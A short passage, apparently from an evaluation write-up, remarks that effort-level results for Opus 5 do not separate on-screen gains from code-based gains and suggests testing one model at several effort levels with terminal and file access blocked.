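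The effort results for Opus 5 don't separate gains made on the screen from gains made in code. Researchers could separate them by running one model at several effort levels on tasks that block the terminal and direct file access.
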